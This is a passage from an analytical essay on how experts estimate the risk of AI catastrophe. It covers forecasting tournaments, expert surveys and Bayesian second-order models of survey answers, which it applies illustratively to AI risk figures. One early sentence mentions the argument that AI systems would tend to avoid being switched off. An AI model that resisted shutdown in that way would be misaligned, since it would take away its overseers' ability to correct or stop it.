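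In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested more directly what experts know about the arguments. Of the 111 AI experts he surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea central to many arguments for catastrophe. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

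The unconcerned aren't necessarily ignorant. Someone can understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the technical name for it. People who find an idea convincing also tend to read more about it, which is why believers in astrology know more of its vocabulary than sceptics do. But if ESPAI's respondents were similar to Field's, most of them gave a probability of catastrophe without having met one of the main arguments for it by name, so their answers can't be treated as a judgment on that literature.

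### Four months of argument

The XPT participants had four months to exchange arguments and could earn money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median did fall from 6 to 3 percent, but that could have happened because of who left, even if no individuals changed their minds. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of experts and 19 percent of superforecasters had dropped out.

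The format may explain part of the failure. In the same discussion, several participants said they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another would have liked calls to work out why people disagreed.

Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have failed to converge because they looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially since no outcome could prove them wrong for decades. People who carefully weighed the evidence should have moved closer together. In support, the researchers point out that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

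People who reason well could also produce that pattern. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts about the next two years and alarming ones about 2100. We can't tell from the extreme long-range forecasts whether they come from a lack of accountability or from a theory that the danger will arrive late.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. The institute had them search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their beliefs the most. This is a sensible response to the deadlock, since events might persuade people whom arguments did not. One such test is already in the XPT, which asked whether the philosopher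 Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

The deadlock, whatever its cause, limits how much an outsider can learn from either group's estimate. Both groups were informed and heard each other's reasons, yet their estimates stayed about a factor of eight apart. At least one group must therefore be badly wrong about the risk, and the debate didn't show which.

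### Why worries about different risks go together

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 percent, and the ratio for AI was similar. Disagreement about machine learning can't explain the gap on nuclear war.

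One explanation is that some people find disasters easier to imagine, or more readily give high probabilities to unlikely events, which would raise all their estimates. A reader of the announcement suggested that personality plays a part, since experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas, and anxious people may see danger everywhere. Nobody appears to have tested this on the participants.

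The other explanation is that people apply the same model of the world to all three risks. Someone who thinks governments are bad at controlling dangerous technology has a good reason to worry about AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons at once. The risks also affect each other, since AI could help terrorists design a pathogen or make a war between great powers more likely. Such a model could spread among people who read the same things. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long prioritized extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

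Estimates of extinction from natural causes could help distinguish the two explanations, because weak governments and advanced AI don't make asteroid strikes or supervolcanic eruptions more likely this century. If people with high estimates for AI also gave much higher estimates than others for natural causes, a general disposition would be the better explanation, and much of each person's answer about AI would reflect that person's disposition rather than the risk. A shared model would be more likely if their estimates for natural causes were ordinary. The XPT included a question on extinction from causes other than human activity, so researchers with access to the individual forecasts could check.

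## How do second-order models recover uncertainty from survey answers?

Two people can both put the chance of an event at 10 percent and differ greatly in how sure they are of that number. One may have followed hundreds of similar cases, while the other has only a vague impression. Their answers look identical in a survey that asks for a single percentage. Economists have tried to recover the difference from patterns in household survey answers. The fullest attempt is the model that Hudomiet and Willis fitted to the survival questions in the Health and Retirement Study.

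The model describes each person's belief as a curve, g(p), which shows how plausible the person finds each possible value p of the probability. Someone with a narrow curve around 10 percent is confident that the chance is close to 10 percent, while someone with a wide curve and the same average also finds values such as 2 or 30 percent plausible. Economists call the curve a second-order belief because it is a belief about a probability.

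### A belief built from cases

The model starts with a person who knows nothing about their chance of reaching 80 and finds every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. This person then learns about similar people, a − 1 of whom reached 80 and b − 1 of whom didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, turns the flat starting curve into a Beta density:

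g(p) ∝ p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The mean of this curve is a/(a + b), and its precision is n = a + b. The flat starting curve has a = b = 1, so n − 2 is the number of cases the person has seen. If seven of ten acquaintances reached 80, then a = 8, b = 4 and n = 12. The mean is 8/12, or 67 percent, and the curve peaks at 7/10, or 70 percent.

The numbers don't have to be whole. Someone whose father died at 78 might count him as less than one full case, because medicine has improved and the father may have lived less healthily.

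Precision determines how far new evidence moves a belief. Suppose two people both have a mean belief of 10 percent, but one has a precision of 10 and the other has a precision of 100. If both learn of one more case in which the event happened, the mean rises to 18 percent for the less certain person and 11 percent for the more certain person. For a single choice between fixed options, standard decision theory uses only the mean, so both should make the same choice. But the less certain person has more reason to look for information before choosing.

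### From the belief to the answer

Survey respondents usually answer such questions in less than a minute. Hudomiet and Willis assume that in that time people report the highest point of their curve, the value that seems most likely, rather than working out its mean. They call this the modal response hypothesis. When a and b are both above 1, the highest point is (a − 1)/(n − 2), the share of known cases in which the event happened.

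| a and b | Shape of the curve | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both above 1 | One peak between 0 and 100% | (a − 1)/(n − 2), perhaps rounded |
| a below 1, b above 1 | Falls steadily from 0 | 0% |
| a above 1, b below 1 | Rises steadily to 100% | 100% |
| Both below 1 | U-shaped, highest at both ends | 50% |

The last rule relies on the evidence that people say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". It doesn't follow from the curve. A person with a U-shaped belief finds the middle values least plausible, so 50 is a strange summary of that belief.

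The economists give the example of a person whose mean belief is 10 percent. Under the hypothesis, this person reports about 10 percent if n is 100 but 0 percent if n is 8. The other rows of this table come from the same formulas.

| Precision n | a | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 9.2%, or 10% after rounding to the nearest 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0% |
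| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |

As this person becomes less sure, their answer falls from about 9 percent to 0, then jumps to 50, while their mean belief stays at 10. The gap between answer and mean is usually smaller for mid-range probabilities, but it doesn't disappear. For example, with a mean of 30 percent and a precision of 5, the formula gives an answer of 17 percent.

Since a is the mean multiplied by n, we can calculate which combinations of mean and precision lead to each focal answer.

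| Mean belief | Answers 50 if n is | Answers 0 if n is | Answers 100 if n is | Reports the peak if n is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 1.11 | 1.11 to 10 | never | above 10 |
| 30% | below 1.43 | 1.43 to 3.33 | never | above 3.33 |
| 50% | below 2 | never | never | above 2 |
| 70% | below 1.43 | never | 1.43 to 3.33 | above 3.33 |
| 90% | below 1.11 | never | 1.11 to 10 | above 10 |

On a chart with the mean on the horizontal axis and precision (n) on the vertical axis, people who answer 50 to mean "don't know" fall in a low hump along the bottom, which is n = 2 high in the middle and n = 1 at the sides. People who answer 0 fall in a wedge on the left that gets taller towards the edge, and people who answer 100 fall in its mirror image on the right. People with confident beliefs near 50 also answer 50, but they are above the hump. At n = 100, for example, such a person thinks the chance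 is almost certainly between 40 and 60 percent.

### Why very low precision can't come from evidence

A precision of 2 means the person has seen no cases. Anything lower would require a negative number of cases, so Bayesian learning from the flat curve can't produce it. Hudomiet and Willis say that people with a precision below 2 have too little knowledge to form a probability based on evidence. They mention that someone who doesn't know whether they have inherited a serious genetic disease has good reason to hold a U-shaped belief, but such cases are far too rare to explain all the 50s.

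A precision above 2 doesn't guarantee that evidence could have produced the belief. In the example with n = 8, a is 0.8, so a person who started from the flat curve would have to have seen the event happen −0.2 times. Reaching a mean of 10 percent from that start requires a precision of at least 10. The boundary of 2 also depends on where people start. Statisticians sometimes start with a = b = 0.5, which makes a precision between 1 and 2 possible after less than one full case.

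It is therefore safer to treat n as a measure of confidence, which may not rest on evidence. The economists themselves recommend this broader reading.

### How the data reveal mean and precision

The model estimates how means and precisions vary across the sample, and how they differ between groups such as men and women. It can't estimate an individual's precision, because each person's mean and precision are both unknown and the model uses only one answer per person.

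To model the mean, Hudomiet and Willis assume that each person's answer comes from a Gompertz survival curve, on which the risk of dying grows exponentially with age. In their fitted model, the risk doubles about every six years for everyone, but frailer people face a higher risk at every age. They estimate the rate of growth from how answers change with age, and the variation in frailty from the average and spread of the answers. A person's estimated frailty can also depend on health, smoking, parents' ages at death and other characteristics.

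The information about precision comes mainly from focal answers (0, 50 and 100). In the model, many focal answers from a group imply that its members are unsure, and a mixture of all three implies that precision varies a lot within the group. Precision can also depend on personal characteristics, and the rest of its variation follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

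Under that last assumption, everyone with a precision below 1 answers 50, so the data can show how many such people there are but not how unsure each one is. The economists acknowledge that nobody may have a U-shaped belief and that all the uninformed answers of 50 may come from people with flat beliefs.

### The fit to the answers and to later deaths

The sample contained 13,038 people aged 54 to 89 who answered the survival question in 2002. On average they were 68, and the question asked about an age 16 years ahead. The average answer was 48 percent.

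For comparison, Hudomiet and Willis fitted a model in which people report the mean of their belief, rounded to the nearest whole percent, and simulated 651,900 answers from each model. The modal response model closely reproduced the real pattern, with about 25 percent of answers at 50 and about 10 percent each at 0 and 100. The mean model did not produce these clusters.

This support is weaker than it looks because the modal response model uses the focal answers to estimate precision, so it should reproduce them, while the mean model cannot produce a cluster of answers at 50. A comparison with a model that allows for coarser rounding would have been a harder test.

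Administrative death records, which also cover people who had left the survey, provide a more independent check. By 2010, 23 percent of the sample had died. Both models' predictions of eight-year survival matched the real rates well up to about age 84. The test is fairly easy for younger respondents, because most people in their fifties and sixties survive eight years whatever they believe about reaching 80.

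The models' estimates differ more in how survival varies between groups. People in fair or poor health in both 2000 and 2002 were 16 percentage points less likely to survive the eight years than people in excellent or very good health. This gap was 15 points in the modal response model and 12 in the mean model. Women were actually 5 points more likely to survive than comparable men, compared with 3 points in the modal response model and 2 in the mean model.

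Some errors appear in both models, which suggests that people really hold the mistaken beliefs. Smokers were 12 points less likely to survive than people who had never smoked, but the modal response model implies that they expected a gap of only 3 points. Former smokers expected almost no gap, but the actual gap was 5 points. People also gave too much weight to their parents' ages at death. Ten more years of a mother's life raised expected survival by 1.4 points but actual survival by only 0.5.

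### Who is least certain?

The estimated precision varies greatly. The third column of the table shows the standard deviation of a belief centred on 50 percent, a measure of how widely the curve spreads around its mean.

| Position in the sample | Precision n | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.4 | 42 points |
| 25th percentile | 1.6 | 31 points |
| Median | 7.2 | 17 points |
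| 75th percentile | 33 | 9 points |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 4 points |

The median respondent is about as sure as someone who has seen five relevant cases. Nearly three in ten respondents have a precision below 2, which in the model means they can only answer 0, 50 or 100 percent.

Precision is about 6 percent higher for each additional year of education and about 16 percent lower for women than for comparable men. The published 2013 version of Hudomiet and Willis's paper also lists smokers among the less certain. A recent decline from excellent or very good health to good lowers precision by about 17 percent, presumably because people don't know how a new illness will develop. People who were in poor health in both survey waves are the most certain and the most pessimistic.

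Oddly, people at a given age seem to hold more precise beliefs about their chances over long periods than over short ones. The distant future should be harder to judge, so focal answers may depend on something besides a lack of evidence.

### The remaining errors at old ages

Only about 20 percent of 90-year-olds survived the next eight years. The modal response model implies that they expected a 45 percent chance of surviving, and the mean model implies 55 percent. Treating some answers of 50 percent as "don't know" therefore removed less than a third of the error. The economists can't tell whether the rest is real optimism or a fault in how the survey measures beliefs.

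In *A Parsimonious Model of Subjective Life Expectancy*, Ludwig and Zimper (2007) explain this error with a different theory of uncertain beliefs. They compared answers in the same survey with life tables that project future improvements in survival. Fifty-year-olds underestimated their chances of survival by about 14 percentage points, while 80-year-old men overestimated their chances of reaching 95 by 17. If people simply learned from experience, their estimates should get closer to the truth as they age, but these respondents' estimates moved away from it.

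In Ludwig and Zimper's model, a stated belief is a weighted average of a probability and a fixed attitude:

stated belief = δ × λ + (1 − δ) × probability

Here δ measures how little the person trusts the probability, and λ measures optimism. If δ is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, a person turns a probability of 90 percent into 78 percent and one of 5 percent into 18.5 percent. In this model δ grows with age, so people's answers depend less on the facts as they get older. The economists suspect that people interpret news about their own survival hopefully to avoid thinking about death.

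A later study by Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues, *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, casts doubt on that motive. It used the survey's direct measures of optimism and mental ability. Optimism raised people's estimates by roughly 10 points and pessimism lowered them by about 5, but neither effect changed much with age. Cognitive weakness, however, lowered estimates by 5 points at age 65 and raised them by 5 at 85. Grevenbrock and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who find it hard to distinguish between probabilities give answers closer to the middle, which are too low when survival is likely and too high when it is not.

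Both models describe the errors of whole age groups, but they don't estimate how sure a particular kind of person is, which is what the modal response model is for. *An interpretation of focal point responses as nonadditive beliefs* comes closer by applying the same family of theories to focal answers. It separates people who repeat a focal answer over several waves from those who don't, and treats the consistent answers as ordinary probabilities, since a person who has said 50 every two years for a decade may well mean it.

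### Rounding or uncertainty?

The simplest alternative explanation for the heaps is that people round definite beliefs. Under Manski and Molinari's method in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, an answer of 50 percent from even the coarsest rounder means a belief between 25 and 75 percent. In the modal response model, the same answer could come from someone whose mean belief is 10 percent.

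In *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, Kleinjans and van Soest (2010) tried to separate the two explanations. They followed 14,584 people through up to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study. In their model, a person first decides whether to refuse the question, say 50 without meaning a probability, or give a real estimate. People who give an estimate then round it to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

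The method relies on the fact that rounding to the nearest multiple of 50 turns beliefs below 25 into 0, those above 75 into 100, and those in between into 50. If rounding explains a large number of 50s, there should also be many 0s and 100s. This was true for questions about receiving an inheritance, leaving one, and working past 62, where rounding explained almost all the 50s. A question about whether poor health would limit the respondent's work had many 50s but few 0s and 100s, so many of those 50s seem to have meant "don't know".

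Kleinjans and van Soest didn't analyse the survival question, and their test couldn't have distinguished unsure people from coarse rounders there, because in the modal response model both groups produce heaps at 0, 50 and 100. But their result shows that the meaning of a 50 depends on the question, so an estimate of how many people are unsure about one subject may not apply to another.

Another approach uses a separate equation to predict who gives a focal answer. Hudomiet and Willis attribute it to Lumsdaine and Potter van Loon's *Wall Street vs. Main Street* (2013), which compared the public's expectations about the stock market with those of financial markets. The two were related, but not one for one, and the link was closer for people who understood the laws of probability better. The separate equation keeps focal answers from distorting the averages without needing a theory of why people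 give them. Without such a theory, though, it can't use those answers to estimate how unsure people are. Hudomiet and Willis accept that these other approaches might correct the averages as well as their own model does.

### Asking people for a range

Researchers can also ask people directly how precise their answers are. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, did this in the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study. They analysed the answers of 1,255 people without dementia about their chance of developing it. After giving a percentage, respondents said whether it was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded then answered again without rounding, and could give a range if they were uncertain.

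In the end, 49 percent gave a precise probability and 47 percent gave a range. Half of the ranges were at least 20 points wide, and a tenth were 80 points or more. Among people who gave a single number first and then a range, 31 percent gave a range that didn't contain the first number. Some people who ended up giving a precise probability had first given a rounded answer, so a round number doesn't always indicate doubt.

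These data allow a direct test of whether focal answers come from unsure people, and the results go against the modal response hypothesis.

| First answer | Called it exact | Gave a range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 16% |
| 50 | 28% | 48% |
| Whole sample | 35% | 47% |

People who answered 50 were hardly more likely than others to give a range, and their ranges were no wider. This result is a serious problem for any model that infers doubt from answers of 50. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that about two thirds of those who answered 50 to the survival question were "just unsure", although that figure was probably too high.

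The zeros are harder to judge. The medical studies that Giustinelli and colleagues cite put the lifetime risk of dementia between about 14 and 37 percent, depending on the group, so someone who answers 0 percent and calls it exact is confident without good grounds. Such answers could still rest on little evidence, as the modal response model implies, but the people who give them don't seem to feel unsure.

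The two methods also give different results about who is uncertain. In the dementia study, more educated people were more likely to give a range, and men and women didn't differ significantly. In the modal response model, more educated people are more certain, and women are less certain than men. Perhaps educated people know more about their survival and are also more willing to admit what they don't know. Either way, inferring uncertainty from focal answers and asking people directly for a range seem to measure different things.

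*Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities* (2012) describes an experiment that used bets, which avoids survey answers of 0 or 50. Participants chose between lotteries, which revealed their attitudes to risk, and then bet on an event at odds from various bookmakers. Some participants' choices fitted a spread of probabilities better than a single one. This supports the idea that second-order beliefs exist, but it doesn't show that people reveal them by answering 0 or 50 in surveys.

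### Do people give the same answer twice?

If people hold a stable belief and report it accurately, they should give similar answers a few weeks apart. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2016) tested this with a Dutch panel whose members answered two surveys, usually in the same month. Both surveys asked for the chance of living to certain ages, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of the paired responses were no more than a week apart.

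The correlations between the two sets of answers were between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Only about 20 percent of the answers were identical. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because someone who answers 63 on one can only answer 6 or 7 on the other. If each person rounds in the same way throughout a survey, 32 to 46 percent of the pairs could express the same belief, depending on the age in the question. Under the most generous assumptions about rounding, 61 to 77 percent could.

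Under that generous assumption, answers of 100 percent in one survey and 55 percent in the other would be consistent. Even so, between a quarter and two fifths of the pairs of answers don't fit any single belief. Health changes are unlikely to explain this, since people who reported the same health in both surveys were no more consistent.

The reliability of the answers falls sharply after about age 68. For people asked about living to 85 or 90, the average answer was around 10 points higher in one survey than in the other. This makes it more plausible that measurement error explains at least some of the optimism that Hudomiet and Willis found among the very old. Random error can also raise the average answer when the true belief is near 0, because answers can't go below 0.

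Yet people's general outlook is stable. When de Bresser combined each person's answers into a survival curve, lasting differences between individuals accounted for 90 percent of the variation that age, sex and other characteristics couldn't explain. These differences had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 between the surveys, so someone who is optimistic in one will usually be optimistic in the other, even if the exact numbers change.

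Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) found even more noise in a survey on household finances. They asked people the same questions twice in one session and again in later rounds. They estimate that 63 percent of the variation in a person's answers between rounds was noise rather than a change of belief. The correlation between rounds was 0.34, and correcting for the noise raised it to 0.58.

The modal response model does not account for such noise. In the model, a person whose belief hasn't changed always gives the same answer, so answers of 40 one week and 60 the next can only mean that the belief changed. With one answer per person, the model's estimates of lasting differences in frailty will include some of the noise. Hudomiet and Willis expect unsure people to give noisier answers. If they are right, repeated questions would provide a measure of precision that doesn't depend on focal answers.

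### Uncertainty about income

Income is a quantity, so researchers can ask about its whole range. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, did this in a 1993 telephone survey of Americans. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest income the household could have over the next year. A computer used these answers to choose four amounts, and the interviewer asked for the percent chance that income would be below each one.

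Suppose a respondent sees a 10 percent chance that their income next year will be below $30,000, a 40 percent chance that it will be below $40,000, an 80 percent chance that it will be below $50,000, and a 95 percent chance that it will be below $60,000. The economists fit the log-normal curve that comes closest to these four answers. The curve has a median of about $42,000, and its middle half spans about $13,000. That span measures how uncertain the respondent is about their income.

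Of the 622 people questioned, 437 gave usable answers. The typical span was $9,600, close to what earlier researchers had inferred from records of actual incomes. But the survey contradicted those researchers' assumptions that the span was the same for every household or proportional to income. Among people who expected about $40,000, a tenth had a span of 0 and another tenth had one of $28,000 or more. As expected income tripled from $20,000 to $60,000, the typical span rose only from $6,700 to $11,700.

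Focal answers are a problem for this method too. It gives a span of 0 to anyone who answers 0 or 100 to at least three of the four questions, which 85 of the 437 respondents did. Someone who answers 0, 0, 50 and 100 therefore appears to know next year's income exactly. Under the modal response model, answering only 0, 50 or 100 would instead be a sign of doubt. Dominitz and Manski also had to exclude 52 people who gave the same probability for all four amounts.

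The form of the questions may affect how much uncertainty people report. A 1989 Italian survey asked people to spread probabilities over fixed ranges of earnings growth and inflation. For 88 percent of the Italians, the standard deviation of expected earnings was less than 2.5 percent of the mean. Only 20 percent of the Americans in Dominitz and Manski's survey were that certain about household income. Dominitz and Manski suggest that Americans may face more uncertainty, but they caution that the surveys differed in many ways.

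Researchers have rarely studied how sure people are of the probabilities they give about income. Giustinelli and colleagues point out that most studies of expectations treat such probabilities as precise. Gouret's check on the stock-fund question, which used the same format as the income survey, is one of the few exceptions.

Being unsure about income is different from being unsure about a probability. A freelancer with twenty years of experience may expect anything from $20,000 to $80,000 next year and still know the odds of each outcome well. An employee at a new company may expect exactly $50,000 unless the company fails, and have no idea how likely failure is. The survey's method would capture the freelancer's uncertainty about income but record the employee's guess about the probability of failure as if it were exact.

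For an event that either happens or doesn't, a single probability describes the entire first-order belief, so asking about more thresholds can't reveal more uncertainty. People's stated confidence is also harder to check. If income expectations are accurate, about a quarter of households should end up below the lower edge of their middle range, and researchers can count how many do. But two people with a mean belief of 10 percent expect an event equally strongly, even if one has a precision of 10 and the other of 100, so researchers can't tell from its outcome whose confidence was justified. The difference appears only when the two people revise their beliefs after seeing new evidence or judge many similar events.

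## What would such a model say about the AI answers?

Nobody appears to have published a rounding model or a second-order model fitted to answers from an AI risk survey, so the calculations below are illustrative. They use the Beta model from the survival study with assumed precision values, whereas Hudomiet and Willis estimated theirs from thousands of answers.

Two existing analyses come fairly close. Adamczewski discusses fitting a curve to each ESPAI respondent's answers about when AI will reach a milestone. The width of such a curve shows how unsure someone is about the date, but not how firmly they hold the probabilities they gave. The other is a 2022 entry in an essay contest on AI risk, for which 42 people gave a probability for each of six steps leading to catastrophe. The entrant repeatedly picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together, which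 produced a wide spread of possible risks. That spread comes from disagreement between people, while a second-order belief describes how unsure one person is of their own probability. Neither determines the other, so everyone in a group could answer 5 percent without being sure of it.

### The belief behind a 5 percent answer

In the Beta model, a person starts out finding every probability equally plausible, learns from n − 2 cases, and reports the peak of the resulting curve. Combining the formulas for the peak and the mean gives a simple rule:

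mean belief = answer + (1 − 2 × answer)/n

For an answer of 5 percent, the last term is 90 percentage points divided by n.

| Precision n | Mean belief behind an answer of 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% |
| 40 | 7.25% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 14% |

The mean is higher than the answer because the curve can't extend below 0 but has a long tail towards higher probabilities, which raises the mean without moving the peak. For a confident person the difference is less than one percentage point. If AI researchers were as unsure about catastrophe as the median respondent in the survival study was about living to a given age (n = 7.2), an answer of 5 percent would correspond to a mean belief of 17.5 percent.

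We can also start from the belief and work out the answer. Suppose a researcher's mean belief is 5 percent. If n is between about 1.05 and 20, the curve is highest at 0, so the researcher writes 0. At n = 40, the peak is at 2.6 percent. A researcher who rounds to the nearest whole percentage writes 5 only once n reaches about 180. If n is below about 1.05, the researcher writes 50 under the model.

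Katja Grace reads the zeros the opposite way. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she says it wouldn't surprise her if many answers of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. Under the Beta model, the mean would change more. A quarter of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes a 0, and if their mean belief was actually 4 percent, the mean for the whole sample would rise by one percentage point.

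### Two errors in opposite directions

In this model, low answers understate people's mean beliefs, while an answer of 50 from someone who has no idea usually overstates theirs. An example with two invented groups of twenty researchers shows how these errors combine. The groups differ in only one person, who writes 50 in group A and 5 in group B.

| Answer | People in group A | People in group B | Mean belief in the model |
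|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 8 | 9 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 14% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 8.8% |

The last column assumes that everyone who didn't write 50 has a precision of 20. With that precision, a person who writes 0 could have a mean belief anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, so the table uses the midpoint. The column also assumes that people who write 50 have no idea of the probability. Under the model, their mean beliefs could be almost anything, so the table gives them the average of everyone else in their group.

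The correction lowers the mean from 9.5 to 8.8 percent in group A and raises it from 7.25 to 8.8 percent in group B. The median rises from 5 to 9.5 percent in both groups, because the people in the middle wrote 5.

Other assumptions change the direction again. If the two people in group A who wrote 50 meant it, the group's corrected mean is 12.9 percent, well above the original figure. If everyone who didn't write 50 has a precision of 100, the corrected mean is about 5.8 percent in both groups, below both original figures. We can't tell whether ESPAI's published means are too high or too low, because nobody has measured how many AI researchers who write 50 mean "don't know" or how unsure the others are.

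### The starting belief

The upward correction comes entirely from the assumption that people start by considering every probability equally plausible. This assumption has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to their evidence, one of which ended in catastrophe. It distorts the estimate little when the question is whether a 65-year-old will reach 80, because the true chance is not far from 50%. For AI, it implies that a person who knew nothing would give extinction a 50% chance.

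Other starting beliefs are at least as reasonable. Suppose people always report the share of known cases that ended in catastrophe, whatever their starting beliefs. The table shows the mean belief behind an answer of 5 percent for four starting beliefs and different amounts of evidence.

| Starting belief | 98 cases | 38 cases | 18 cases | 8 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability equally plausible | 5.9% | 7.25% | 9.5% | 14% |
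| Every division among five outcomes equally plausible | 5.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Every order of magnitude equally plausible | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Average of 1%, held as firmly as if based on ten cases | 4.6% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

The second row fits ESPAI's five-outcome question. A person with no information would give each outcome an average of 20 percent, so the correction pulls answers towards 20 percent instead of 50. If AI Impacts had offered ten outcomes, the pull would be towards 10 percent, although nobody's belief about extinction should depend on how many outcomes a questionnaire lists.

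In the third row, a person with no information thinks the risk is as likely to be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. This starting belief has the same effect as adding one imaginary case in which nothing went wrong, so it turns the correction slightly downward. (It needs a lower limit to be a proper probability distribution, but a limit of 1 in a million changes these figures by less than 0.1 percentage points.) The sceptical starting belief in the last row lowers the estimate further, to 2.8 percent for someone with only eight cases' worth of evidence.

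The same answer and the same evidence can therefore reflect a mean belief of 14 percent or 2.8 percent. We couldn't determine which is right by collecting more survey responses, because in this version of the model, people who have considered the same cases all give the same number, even if their starting beliefs differ.

It is also unclear what would count as a case. Read literally, an answer of 5 percent from someone with a precision of 20 means they know of eighteen advanced AI systems and that 0.9 of these destroyed humanity. Real respondents can only use analogies. Someone who thinks of earlier technologies that people feared will find few catastrophes, while someone who thinks of species that met a more capable competitor will find many. They disagree mainly about which analogy to use, and the model cannot represent that disagreement.

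### Do AI researchers report a peak?

Hudomiet and Willis meant their hypothesis to describe a "gut response" after about fifteen seconds of thought. Many ESPAI respondents seem to answer this way, since the survey covers a lot of subjects in about fifteen minutes. The hypothesis fits the XPT poorly, because participants spent months on their forecasts and wrote out their reasons.

Some ESPAI answers may not come from a personal curve. A researcher who remembers the headline about 5 percent and writes 5 is repeating a summary of other people's answers. If a hundred respondents do this, the model treats their answers as a hundred separate beliefs that peak in the same place, and raises every one. Other respondents choose a number to convey a message, such as 5 for "small but real" or 50 for "this is an emergency". The correction is meaningless for such an answer, because the answer isn't the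 peak of a curve.

The zeros are a particular problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field's survey of AI experts, reports that Yann LeCun considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero. He has argued this in public for years, so his zero surely reflects confidence. If many of the zeros in ESPAI are like his, raising them to 2.5 percent would attribute doubts to people who have none. The dementia study by Giustinelli and colleagues suggests that such confident zeros could be common, since nearly three quarters of those who first answered 0 called their answer exact.

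Even for survival, the model works less well when probabilities are low. Hudomiet and Willis used it to estimate how health affects the chance of living from 75 to 95, which few people do. Based on actual deaths, people in poor health were 27 percentage points less likely to survive those twenty years than people in excellent health. The model's estimate of the gap was 16 points, about two fifths too small, though closer than the 9 points from the model in which people report their mean belief.

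The economists could find this error because they had death records. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so a model with a badly wrong starting belief could fit the survey answers perfectly without anyone noticing.

### What two answers per person could reveal

ESPAI has one advantage over the survival study, which used a single answer from each person, because nearly all ESPAI respondents answered two related questions, the five-outcome question and one of the three versions of the extinction question. Grace and colleagues note that the answers to the two types of question were close, which might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction-level. If so, the second question nearly repeats the first.

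Comparing a person's two answers can help show whether a 50 means "don't know". It could also replace the crudest assumption in the invented groups, which is that people who write 50 have the same average belief as everyone else. If people wrote 50 because they had no idea, the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes could be a better guide to what they believe.

Researchers can also use the pairs to test whether zeros come from unsure people. Respondents saw a randomly chosen version of the extinction question, so researchers can group them by their answer to the five-outcome question and compare the three versions within each group. Unsure people should be more easily influenced by the wording. It would support the Beta model if the wording had a larger effect on people who gave extremely bad outcomes a 0 than on those who gave a 5. If the people who wrote 0 did so again whatever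 the wording, they were probably confident. The test could detect only a fairly large difference, because even if a quarter of the 2023 respondents wrote 0, only about 165 of them would have seen each of the two less common versions.

The pairs are harder to use for measuring how noisy the answers are. Suppose the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6. Roughly 40 percent of the variation would then not be shared between the two questions, but part of this could be a real difference of opinion about two slightly different events. Some respondents may also remember their first number and repeat it, which would make unstable beliefs look stable. The answers certainly contain some noise, even from a group this numerate. Grace and colleagues had to discard some of the 2023 answers about milestones from 206 of 2,752 respondents. These answers gave a milestone a lower probability of having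 happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible.

Two answers are still too few to estimate one person's precision. A researcher who writes 3 percent and then 10 percent may be very unsure, or may have firm views and see the two questions differently. Since both questions ask for a percentage, the pairs provide no evidence about the starting belief, or about whether researchers would give much lower numbers in the "1 in X" format, as members of the public did.

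### Respondents who said their numbers were unstable

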